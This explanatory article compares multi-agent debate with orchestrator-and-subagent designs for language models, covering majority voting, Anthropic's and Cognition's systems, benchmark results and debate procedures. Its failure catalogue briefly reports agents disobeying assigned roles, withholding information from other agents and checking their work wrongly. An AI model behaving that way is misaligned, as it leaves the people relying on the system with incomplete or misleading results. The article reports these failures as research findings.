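# Multi-agent debate compared with orchestrator-and-subagent designs for AI systems

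## What multi-agent debate and orchestration are

Multi-agent debate and orchestration are two ways of using several copies of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work on one problem. In a debate, every copy answers the same question, reads the other answers and revises its own. In an orchestrated system, one copy divides the problem into parts, gives them to other copies and combines their results.

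Suppose an investor wants to know whether a company's accounts hide a loss. The evidence is in five years of regulatory filings, transcripts of analyst calls, and an annual report with a hundred pages of notes.

A debate might give three agents, A, B and C, the same annual report and the same question. A answers no, because the cash flow matches the reported profit. B answers yes, and points to a note saying that the company sold a subsidiary to a director's relative just before year-end. C answers no. Each agent then receives the other two agents' arguments and writes a new answer. A may find that its cash-flow check left out the subsidiary and change its answer to yes, or B may find that the sale price was ordinary and change its answer to no. After two or three rounds, either the answers agree or the system takes a vote.

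An orchestrator would begin by assigning tasks to subagents. One searches the notes for transactions with related parties, another compares the filings for changes in accounting method, and a third searches the transcripts for questions the managers avoided. None of them has access to the others' work. Each returns a page of findings, and the orchestrator has to connect the sale in the notes with the change of method in the filings, which concern the same subsidiary.

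With the same three workers, the debate produces three judgments of one document, while the orchestrator produces a single judgment based on three documents. In the debate, B and C have also read the annual report, so they can object if A misreads it. In the orchestrator design, if a subagent misreads the filings, only the orchestrator can object, and it has seen only a summary of them.

### Agents, context windows and rounds

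An agent is a running instance of a language model with its own instructions and context, and often with tools such as web search. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines agents more narrowly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Many debate experiments use agents without tools. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in the text each has received.

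That text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to a working memory. Its size is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's current flagship models hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A long search can still fill the window with material that the model needs only once. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of delegation in office tasks, identifies this clutter as a cause of bad decisions later in the same task.

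Token counts also measure how much computation a system uses. Three agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds write nine answers, while a single agent writes one. A fair comparison therefore gives each design the same token budget, which is the amount of text it may generate for a task.

The orchestrator, also called the lead agent, main agent or parent agent, splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the result. A subagent does one assigned part and reports back. In its documentation for the programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic recommends a subagent for any side task that would flood the main conversation with search results or logs, because the subagent does the work in its own context and "returns only the summary". According to Ding and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor support the same design.

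A debate round is one exchange in which every agent reads earlier answers and gives a new one. The agents write their first answers independently, and these make up round 0. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, describes the usual procedure, in which each agent in round *t* receives the original question and its peers' answers from round *t* − 1. Some papers number the independent answers as round 1, so a "two-round debate" can contain one exchange or two.

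### Five arrangements

Topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes five arrangements largely by topology. Orchestration is its centralized arrangement and debate its decentralized one.

| Arrangement | Who can send messages to whom | On the company's accounts |
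|---|---|---|
| Single agent | There is only one agent | One agent reads all the documents in turn and answers |
| Independent | Each agent to a final collecting step, never to another agent | Three agents examine the accounts separately, and the last step gathers what they wrote |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each subagent to one another | Three subagents read different documents and report to the orchestrator |
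| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | Three agents answer, read one another's arguments and revise |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, with some links between subagents | The subagent on the filings asks the subagent on the notes about the sale before both report |

As agents are added, the number of communication channels grows faster in a debate where everyone reads everyone else than in an orchestrator design. An orchestrator with ten subagents has 20 one-way channels, two for each subagent. Ten debaters have 10 × 9 = 90, and each debater needs room in its context window for nine other answers. Neither design guarantees a small number of model calls, which grows in much the same way in both. If each of *n* agents takes up to *k* steps, a debate of *d* rounds needs on the order of *d* × *n* × *k* calls, and an orchestrator that sends out work *r* times needs on the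 order of *r* × *n* × *k*.

In this scheme, an agent that checks its own work still counts as a single agent, however many times it does so. The independent arrangement of Kim and colleagues ends by joining the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so a poor score for it is not evidence against majority voting.

Hybrids exist in products as well as in experiments. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead assigns tasks to teammates, and the teammates can message each other directly. In one suggested use, which is close to a debate inside a hierarchy, the user asks for five teammates, each with its own theory about an unexplained software fault, and tells them to try to disprove one another's theories.

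### What counts as a debate

Researchers have used the word loosely. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Some authors require the debaters to end in agreement and others do not; some put a judge in charge of the exchange. For their survey, Motger and colleagues settled on criteria that leave both points open:

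- Two or more AI agents hold a discussion.
- The agents can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds.
- All of them are trying to solve the same task.

The survey does not count self-reflection by one agent as debate, so an agent that rereads its own verdict on the accounts and corrects it does not qualify. It also excludes one-way feedback, such as when a reviewer agent marks up an analyst agent's draft and the analyst has no chance to answer. Finally, it excludes agents that do distinct subtasks and pass the results along, as the three subagents do with their three sets of documents.

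These criteria classify systems by the exchange between agents, regardless of which agent directs the others. If an orchestrator gives two subagents the same question, then repeatedly shows each the other's answer and asks both to respond, the subagents are debating and the orchestrator is their moderator. The criteria also require only that agents be able to disagree, so three agents that give the same answer in round 0 are still debating, although the debate is not very useful.

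The surveyed studies cover a narrower range than the definition allows. In most of them, the pattern of communication stays fixed, every debater reads every other debater's full text, and a vote decides the outcome. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field adopted this pattern by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. Their last search for papers was in July 2025. General claims about what debate does therefore mostly describe one kind of debate, among models that are now more than a year old.

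### Majority vote, the baseline

The simplest way to use several agents is to ask them separately and take the most common answer. This is a majority vote, usually called self-consistency when all the answers are samples from one model. A vote is not a debate, because it involves no discussion, but it is the baseline for everything that follows because round 0 of any debate already supplies the answers for one. The later rounds require extra computation, which is worthwhile only if they produce better answers than the vote.

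The case for voting rests on probability theory that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. For example, suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are right.

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
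- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The sum is about 0.84, so the majority of five agents is right more often than a single agent, even though none of them reads another's reasoning. Nine such agents would reach 90%, and twenty-five would reach 98%. The effect reverses for agents that are wrong more often than right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

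The gain from voting depends on the agents making independent errors, which is unlikely with copies of one model because they have the same training and tend to get the same questions wrong. If all five agents always gave the same answer, the vote would be right 70% of the time, as often as any one of them. If they gave the same answer on half of the questions and erred independently on the other half, the majority would be right about 77% of the time, which is half the gain from full independence. Adding agents would help only on the independent half, so accuracy could not exceed 85% however many were added.

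*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general form. Let *N* agents each be right with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between one agent's being right and another's. The variance of the share of agents that are right is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

When *ρ* is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, and the share settles near *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is then almost always right. When *ρ* is positive, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, and most agents will still be wrong together on some questions, however many agents vote.

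Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli estimated the equivalent number of independent voters by dividing the number of models *k* by 1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*, where *φ* is the average correlation between the models' errors. With *φ* at 0.39, nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and five models to about 2. The majority was right on 72% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%.

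I would not rely on the exact size of that gap. In Kohli's test, an answer is right if it agrees with the majority of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from the group on which the annotators disagreed most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be shared readings of an ambiguous sentence.

But the pattern also appears on questions with more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports similar agreement in trading signals from models that did not communicate with each other.

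In the Colombian test, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, about 14 percentage points more than the majority got right. This difference is the recoverable headroom, the share of questions on which some agent is right but the majority vote is wrong. A vote counts an outnumbered agent's answer but ignores its reasons. A debate presents those reasons to the other agents, who may change their answers before the vote. They may also persuade the outnumbered agent to abandon a correct answer, so a debate can end in wrong unanimity, with all agents giving the same incorrect answer.

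### Two purposes of debate

So far, debate has aimed to produce a better answer. The agents cooperate, the system takes their final answer by vote or consensus, and researchers compare its accuracy with that of a majority vote using similar compute. Debate in this sense goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which copies of a model answered separately and then revised their answers over several rounds.

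An older line of work uses debate to help a judge, a person or model that decides the debate but is not a debater. It began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed that two agents compete to convince a human of their answers.

In this kind of debate, the debaters are opponents who may know far more than the judge. An investor who cannot read five years of filings might still follow an argument over one suspicious sale if one agent has a strong incentive to expose it and the other to explain it away. This makes debate a candidate for scalable oversight, which seeks ways for a weaker supervisor to check the work of a stronger system. The debate succeeds if the judge decides correctly more often than with other kinds of help. A common comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer. Debate could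 help the judge in this way without making the debaters themselves more accurate, since they may have known the answer from the start.

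## How an orchestrator divides work among subagents

Whatever the task, an orchestrator usually makes a plan, writes a brief for each subagent, collects the reports, checks them, sends out more work if something is missing, and writes the answer. Information can get lost at each handover. In June 2025, Anthropic published one of the fullest public accounts of such a system, describing Claude's research feature, which searches the web and a user's own files.

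### Plans and briefs

In its plan, the orchestrator decides which parts of the work can run at the same time. In the example of the company's accounts, it can give the notes, the filings and the transcripts to three subagents because none of them needs another's result to begin. If the investor asked instead whether the director's relative paid a fair price for the subsidiary, one agent would have to find the sale before any other could look for comparable prices. Splitting those steps among subagents would save no time and would add a handover between steps.

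The plan also sets how much effort to spend, which agents judge badly. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers then wrote rules of thumb into the lead agent's instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context window because the system truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan.

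Each subagent then receives a brief, which is often its only information about the task. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

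A precise brief can still leave out something the subagent needs. Suppose the investor mentioned early in the conversation that the company once changed the date its financial year ends. If the orchestrator doesn't pass this on, the subagent reading the filings may compare a nine-month period with a twelve-month one and report a fall in revenue. The orchestrator will have no obvious reason to doubt the report.

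### Separate contexts

Running subagents in parallel saves time. Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five at once, and each uses three or more tools in parallel. Compared with running the subagents and tools one at a time, this cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

Delegating work also keeps the orchestrator's context clear, because each subagent returns only a summary. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that this matters more than speed in long-running work, because every token in the orchestrator's context competes for its attention. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, bases the argument on a single incident and calls it exploratory, but others who work with these tools agree. The developer Simon Willison gives the example of a subagent that runs a long test suite and reports only the failures.

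The test runner is also an example of specialization, since a subagent can have its own instructions and tools. Limiting those tools can also prevent accidents. If a subagent can read files but has no tool for changing them, it will waste time if it misunderstands its brief, but it won't damage the project.

Subagents that work separately can't adjust to one another. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent waited for a whole batch to finish and could not redirect a subagent in the meantime, so one slow search could delay everything. In the example of the company's accounts, the subagent reading the notes might find the suspicious sale within a minute. The subagent on the filings would search differently with that information, but it gets the information only if the orchestrator sends it out again.

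### Reports, checks and synthesis

A subagent's report is useful because it is short, so the subagent has to choose what to leave out without seeing what the others have found. The subagent reading the filings may find a dozen changes in accounting method and report only the three largest. If a smaller change involves the subsidiary in the suspicious sale, that information won't reach the orchestrator.

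The orchestrator can catch some problems in subagents' reports by checking whether each report answers its brief and whether any two reports contradict each other. It can also check an important claim against the original document, but this adds some of the text that delegation was supposed to keep out of its context. Omissions are harder to catch than errors because the report contains no claim to check.

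In Anthropic's system, the lead agent reads the subagents' findings and decides whether to create more subagents or change its strategy. When it has enough information, a separate citation agent matches claims in the report with their sources in the documents. That step can expose an unsupported claim, but it comes too late to recover a fact that a subagent left out.

### What Anthropic's system gained and what it cost

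The research system used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. It outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic did not give the underlying scores, so this could be, for example, a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent succeeded by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

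Anthropic also reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used almost 4 times as many tokens as a single agent. The extra tokens may explain part of the 90.2% improvement, because token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

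So the test doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an agent with a full context window can't simply keep reading, and fresh windows are one way to do more work. But newer models hold more text and manage it better. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, subagents improved the BrowseComp results of the later Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a decline, but the smaller one is a reason not to assume that subagents will double performance.

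### Cognition's objection

One day before Anthropic published its account, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised developers against the approach. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a hypothetical orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

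Giving both subagents the original request would help only a little, because in real use the request comes out of a long conversation, and any detail of that conversation may affect how a part should look. Yan therefore recommended sharing the full record of what each agent had done. Even then, two subagents working at the same time may choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is drawing. Yan argued more generally that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that these decisions conflict when several agents act at once.

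Yan's alternative was a single agent that does everything in sequence. For tasks too long for one context window, a second model compresses the history into its key events and decisions. Working in sequence removes the conflict between parallel workers, but a compressed history can lose a detail as easily as a subagent's report can. Yan admitted that the compression was hard to get right.

Anthropic reports that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that tasks with many dependencies between agents were a poor fit for its multi-agent system. Research subagents mostly read. If two of them research the same thing, the system wastes tokens, and if they return conflicting facts, the orchestrator can compare them. But two subagents writing parts of the same program have to agree on dozens of small choices that the orchestrator's instructions don't cover.

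### Subagents in 2026

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some designs now worked at Cognition, provided that only one agent wrote while others contributed information or criticism. In one design, a reviewer agent examines code that Devin has written. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. These are the company's own figures, and Yan did not give a false-alarm rate.

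The reviewer works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context. It is more likely to question a decision if it doesn't know the reasons for it, and a short context leaves it more attention for the code. The coding agent, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which of the reviewer's complaints to act on. The earlier advice to share everything still applies to agents that build, because a builder's part won't fit unless it knows what has already been decided.

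Cognition has also built an orchestrator of the usual kind, a manager Devin that splits a large task among child Devins. The early faults Yan lists match the losses described above. Managers wrote overly detailed instructions despite having little information about the code. They also wrote as if the children had the same context they did. Children didn't pass on discoveries useful to the others unless Cognition's engineers had specifically arranged for that.

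Anthropic takes a similar precaution about writing in Claude Code. Its documentation says that Explore, the built-in subagent for exploring a codebase, has read-only tools and cannot write or edit files. The main agent tells it how thorough to be. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* lists typical tasks: tracing how an existing service handles logins, finding a shared function for formatting dates, or checking whether a suitable interface component already exists. None of these requires the project's full history, so the main agent's brief is unlikely to omit much that the subagent needs.

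By October 2026 Anthropic was advising some customers to remove subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) covers when to move a subagent's work back into the main agent. A single agent can instead load instructions and tools only when it needs them, which protects its context without a handover. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the article, many companies had copied their organization charts, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns. Different teams built these overlapping subagents, and each team tested only its own part. One unnamed customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. Anthropic also estimates that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, according to Coleman's *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework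 for Developers* (2026).

Yet very large teams can work. In November 2026 Anthropic described how 1,000 agents had worked together to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, with general tools and a shared database. Formal proofs suit this approach unusually well because a computer can check each piece, whoever wrote it. Yan had noticed that earlier demonstrations, in which swarms of agents built a web browser or a compiler, also had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

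### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a more systematic record of failure than company accounts, which are selective. It draws on traces, the full logs of what agents wrote and did, from seven popular multi-agent systems. Expert annotators read 150 traces and developed categories of failure from what they found, without starting from a fixed list. When annotators labelled the same traces independently, their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers checked a language model's labels against the human ones, then used the model to apply the categories to 1,642 traces.

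The result was 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found.

| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.8%) |
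| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

Many of these failures could happen to an agent working alone. Repeated steps and the failure to stop make up more than a quarter of the total, while ignoring or withholding information, the failures most obviously tied to teamwork, make up less than 3%. That figure probably understates how often handovers go wrong. If an assumption never reaches a subagent, the annotator records that the subagent disobeyed the specification or drifted off the task.

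The shares also don't show which faults ruin a run. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on agents that investigate problems step by step, offers some evidence. It applied the same categories to runs by three newer models and compared the failures with the successes. Wrong checking showed the largest gap between the two. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. An orchestrator that accepts a bad report is therefore a more worrying sign than one that repeats a search.

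Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends their list of faults to systems where each agent keeps private information. Some faults disappear in these systems, such as losing a shared conversation history, while others become more serious, such as failing to ask for clarification. The paper also lists "delegation without integration", which is closely related to ignoring another agent's input.

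### Automatic and hand-made division

In all the systems above, people decided roughly how the agents should work together. Several research groups have tried to automate that decision, and Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six of the resulting systems:

- DyLAN gives four agents different roles and drops the less useful ones as they go.
- MAS-Zero redesigns its team several times for each question.
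- ADAS and AFlow search for a good workflow in advance, using a small set of practice questions.
- MaAS and MAS-Orchestra choose from a menu of methods for each question.

The baseline was a majority vote over five answers from one model. The table gives the results with GPT-5, taking whichever automatic system scored highest on each test. Costs are in dollars for the whole test.

| Test | Five-answer vote | Best automatic system |
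|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 87.4%, $46 | MaAS: 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 33.9%, $116 | MAS-Zero: 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1%, $286 | DyLAN: 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 83.9%, $67 | MaAS: 81.6%, $126 |

Choosing the best of the six automatic systems after seeing the results gives them an advantage, but they still lose to the vote on three of the four tests. The other five often did far worse. On BrowseComp-Plus, ADAS cost nearly ten times as much as the vote and scored 16 percentage points lower.

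The exception was hard mathematics, where five of the six systems beat the vote with GPT-5. Some also did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none did with the weaker GPT-4o. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model has to be fairly capable before a complicated arrangement helps it. The evidence is thin, since the test had 168 questions and a lead of 4.3 points is about seven of them. MAS-Orchestra came within a point of MAS-Zero for $147, so the high price wasn't essential. Systems also beat the vote in a few other cases. For example, DyLAN with Gemini scored 87.3% on the science questions against the vote's 83.1%, though in a single run.

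These tests may have had little work to divide. To find out, the researchers wrote a finance task with obvious parts. In one example, George, Kevin and Michael have each made several share trades, and each sold Nvidia shares at $184.84 on 22 January. The question is who could have bought those shares earliest and still made an overall profit of at least 1%. George needed a price of $189.67 or less, which was available on 29 December. Michael needed $181.82 or less, which was not available until 20 January. Kevin needed $165.97 or less, which was never available, so the answer is George. Each investor's result can be worked out separately before the final comparison.

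With GPT-5, the vote got 57.0% of these questions right. The best automatic system scored six percentage points higher but cost almost twice as much. A pipeline the researchers designed by hand got 96.5% right and cost $555, compared with $478 for the vote.

The hand-made pipeline follows the structure of the problem. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors, profit targets and the rule for choosing the winner. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third receives only those trades and prices and does the calculation. An ordinary Python program assigns the work, processes all the investors in parallel and compares the final dates. The briefs have a fixed form, so they can't be vague, and George's prices don't clutter the context of an agent working on Michael's.

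Most of the automatic systems combined methods for answering a whole question, such as voting, self-criticism or debate, so they answered it several times instead of dividing it this way. Half of AFlow's 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases with GPT-5, and in a test with GPT-4o, four identical assistants did slightly better than a team with specialist roles. ADAS writes its own code and could in principle have found a better division. But it had only 16 practice questions for the finance task, so one lucky answer moved a design's score by six points, making it hard to tell which designs were better.

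The 96.5% is not a fair estimate of what subagents add in general. The same people designed the pipeline and the task, and they used a program for the last step, which avoided arithmetic errors. They didn't test a single agent that followed the same steps with the same program, so some of the gain may come from the procedure and the code. With GPT-4o, the pipeline scored 22.6%, against 22.1% for the vote, because the subagents kept making retrieval and calculation mistakes that dividing the work could not fix.

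## How to run a debate that ends in one answer

In a debate nobody has to divide the task, so there is less to design than in an orchestrated system. The designer decides what the agents show one another, how often they revise, and how to turn their final answers into one. Most debates since 2023 are variations on the design Du and colleagues used that year.

### The standard procedure

1. Each agent answers the question independently, with its reasoning (round 0).
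2. A program copies the other agents' full answers into a message to each agent and asks for an updated answer.
3. Every agent revises its answer, using what the others wrote in the previous round.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. It returns the most common of the final answers.

In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other set up the wrong equation, settled on 40 rubies by trial and error, and answered 225. A vote on these first answers would have been a tie. After reading the correct solution, the second agent accepted the 140 rubies but still subtracted 35 from the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 only in the next round.

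In the code that Du and colleagues released for school maths problems, a short prompt gives each agent the others' solutions to use "as additional information". It then repeats the problem and requires a single number in a fixed format, so that the program can extract and count the answers. If all three agents end with different numbers, the code returns the first agent's answer. This choice is arbitrary, and a designer could use another round or a judge instead.

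Small changes in the prompt's wording affect how long the agents disagree. Debates ended sooner when agents received a prompt to update their answers "based off the opinion of other agents" than when the prompt described those opinions as "additional advice". Du and colleagues found the agents fairly agreeable in general, and suggested that training to follow instructions and please human raters might be the reason.

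In most of the original experiments, three GPT-3.5 agents each answered a question, read one another's answers and then answered again. This is two rounds in the paper's terms, and it produces six answers in all. On arithmetic problems with six numbers, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 75.0% and the debate 81.8%. On school maths, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%. The released code draws 100 school maths questions, so the debate's lead over the vote there is about four questions. Later studies have not always found that debate beats a vote.

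Some debates reached a correct answer that no agent had given at first, which a vote cannot do because it only chooses among the answers already given. For example, two agents had to work out 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18. One answered 269 and the other 369, and after reading each other's work both gave the correct answer, 275.

The final count also requires answers that a program can compare. Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists. No two biographies are identical, so their code checked each agent's last version against a list of known facts instead of counting matching answers. Debate still helped, because agents tended to disagree about the facts they were unsure of and to leave them out.

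### Two sides and a judge

An agent that reviews its own answer tends to repeat it, even if it is wrong. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) calls this "degeneration of thought" and describes a debate that forces disagreement. An affirmative debater answers first. A negative debater then receives the instruction "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and has to give its own reasons and answer. They take turns, and each can read everything said so far.

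A third agent acts as the judge. After each round, it decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution and, if so, ends the debate. If the debaters reach the three-round limit without a correct solution, the judge picks the best answer from the whole transcript without taking a vote.

In one test question, a small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius, and the debaters must say how many times the small circle turns. The correct answer is 4. The ratio of the two circumferences gives the obvious answer, 3, but leaves out the extra turn from the trip around the large circle. The negative side raised this objection, and the judge accepted its answer. On 200 questions with traps like this, GPT-3.5 alone got 26% right, a majority vote over several of its answers got 29.5%, and the debate got 37%. The stronger GPT-4 got 51% on its own.

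Liang and colleagues chose tasks where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, so the negative debater, which is told to disagree, will often be right. In 200 debates with GPT-4 in all three roles, the judge sided with the negative debater 124 times and the affirmative 67 times. On ordinary questions, where the first answer is usually right, the negative debater would more often have to argue for a wrong answer, and the result would depend on the judge recognizing the mistake.

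Even on these tasks, Liang and colleagues found that prompting debaters to disagree on every point worked worse than a milder prompt to disagree. They suspected that the stronger prompt made debaters try to win instead of looking for the answer.

The choice of judge mattered less than the choice of debaters. In a translation task that human raters scored from 1 to 5, using GPT-3.5 in every role scored 3.69. Replacing only the judge with Vicuna, a weaker model, lowered the score to 3.47, while replacing only the debaters lowered it to 3.25. Liang and colleagues warn that a judge may favour a debater running on its own model. A GPT-4 judge favoured GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, whichever side GPT-4 was on, but GPT-4 was also the better model, so the judge may have favoured it for its better answers.

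This design is still in use. A tutorial for AgentScope, a framework for building agents, sets up an affirmative side, a negative side and a moderator, with prompts that closely follow the originals. The two debaters don't see the moderator's messages.

### The design choices

A designer has to make about a dozen decisions. Motger and colleagues counted 151 debate designs in the 141 studies they reviewed. Some designs compare two settings, so a row's shares can add up to more than 100%.

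| Choice | Most common setting | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The same model for every agent: 81.5% | Different models: 27.8% |
| Personas | Different personas: 53.6% | One shared persona: 44.4% |
| Who reads whom | Everyone reads everyone: 72.2% | A partial network, such as a ring or chain: 23.2% |
| Order | All agents answer at once: 47.0% | Agents speak in turn: 42.4% |
| What agents read | Full text: 86.1% | Summaries: 10.6% |
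| Who decides | The debaters together: 52.3% | A judge: 39.1% |

Researchers have compared full text with summaries, full networks with partial ones, and simultaneous with sequential speaking in only a handful of studies. They have rarely tested how these choices interact, for example whether a partial network works better with a vote or with a judge.

Debates commonly use three agents, though Du and colleagues found further gains with more. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tried one to ten agents on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and found that accuracy rose slightly with the number of agents. Some of that gain probably comes from having more answers to vote on, which doesn't require debate. But Liang and colleagues found that translation scores fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four, because the debaters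 lost track of one another's views as the transcript grew. That was a problem with 2023 models. Current models handle long text much better, so the choice of how many agents to use now depends more on cost.

Most researchers use the same model for every agent because it makes experiments easier to interpret. If a debate between a strong and a weak model beats the weak one, the improvement may come entirely from the strong model, so a debate among mixed models should at least beat the best of them working alone. Different models might make different errors, though the models in Kohli's test shared many of theirs.

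Roles are instructions that make agents behave differently, some more than others. A persona tells an agent to answer as, say, an auditor or a lawyer. Motger and colleagues cite a study in which personas alone did not reliably produce different reasoning, so its designers also gave the agents different methods. For the company's accounts, having one agent start from the cash flow and another from the notes would probably help more than calling one an auditor and the other a lawyer. Assigning opposite sides, as Liang and colleagues did, guarantees a disagreement but may create an unnecessary one.

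Kaesberg and colleagues found that general instructions about tone had little effect. Asking agents to be critical raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 1.1 percentage points, but the gain was not reliable. The researchers also had agents share their reasoning but withhold their final answers, hoping to stop them from simply agreeing, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

Other roles help to run the debate. Of the designs in the survey, 38.4% have a judge, 21.9% a summarizer and 17.2% a leader that manages turns. Only 6.0% have a verifier to check whether statements are correct. A verifier is one of the few roles that can bring in new evidence, for example by running the code the debaters are arguing about.

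### Who reads what, and in what order

In the standard procedure, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In a sparse network, each agent reads only a few, such as those of its two neighbours in a ring. Motger and colleagues report that a sparse network can match or exceed the accuracy of a full one with much less computation. Both correct and incorrect arguments take longer to spread around a ring.

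Speaking in turn lets each agent respond to the latest argument, but it gives the first speaker a lot of influence. In the default setup of Kaesberg and colleagues, the first agent proposed a solution and the others often just polished it. Having every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, in which agents wrote separate drafts, saw only the solutions from the previous turn, and could not otherwise talk, raised it by 7.4 points but worked only with voting. This version is close to the procedure of Du and colleagues. These gains are a good reason to have agents answer independently in round 0.

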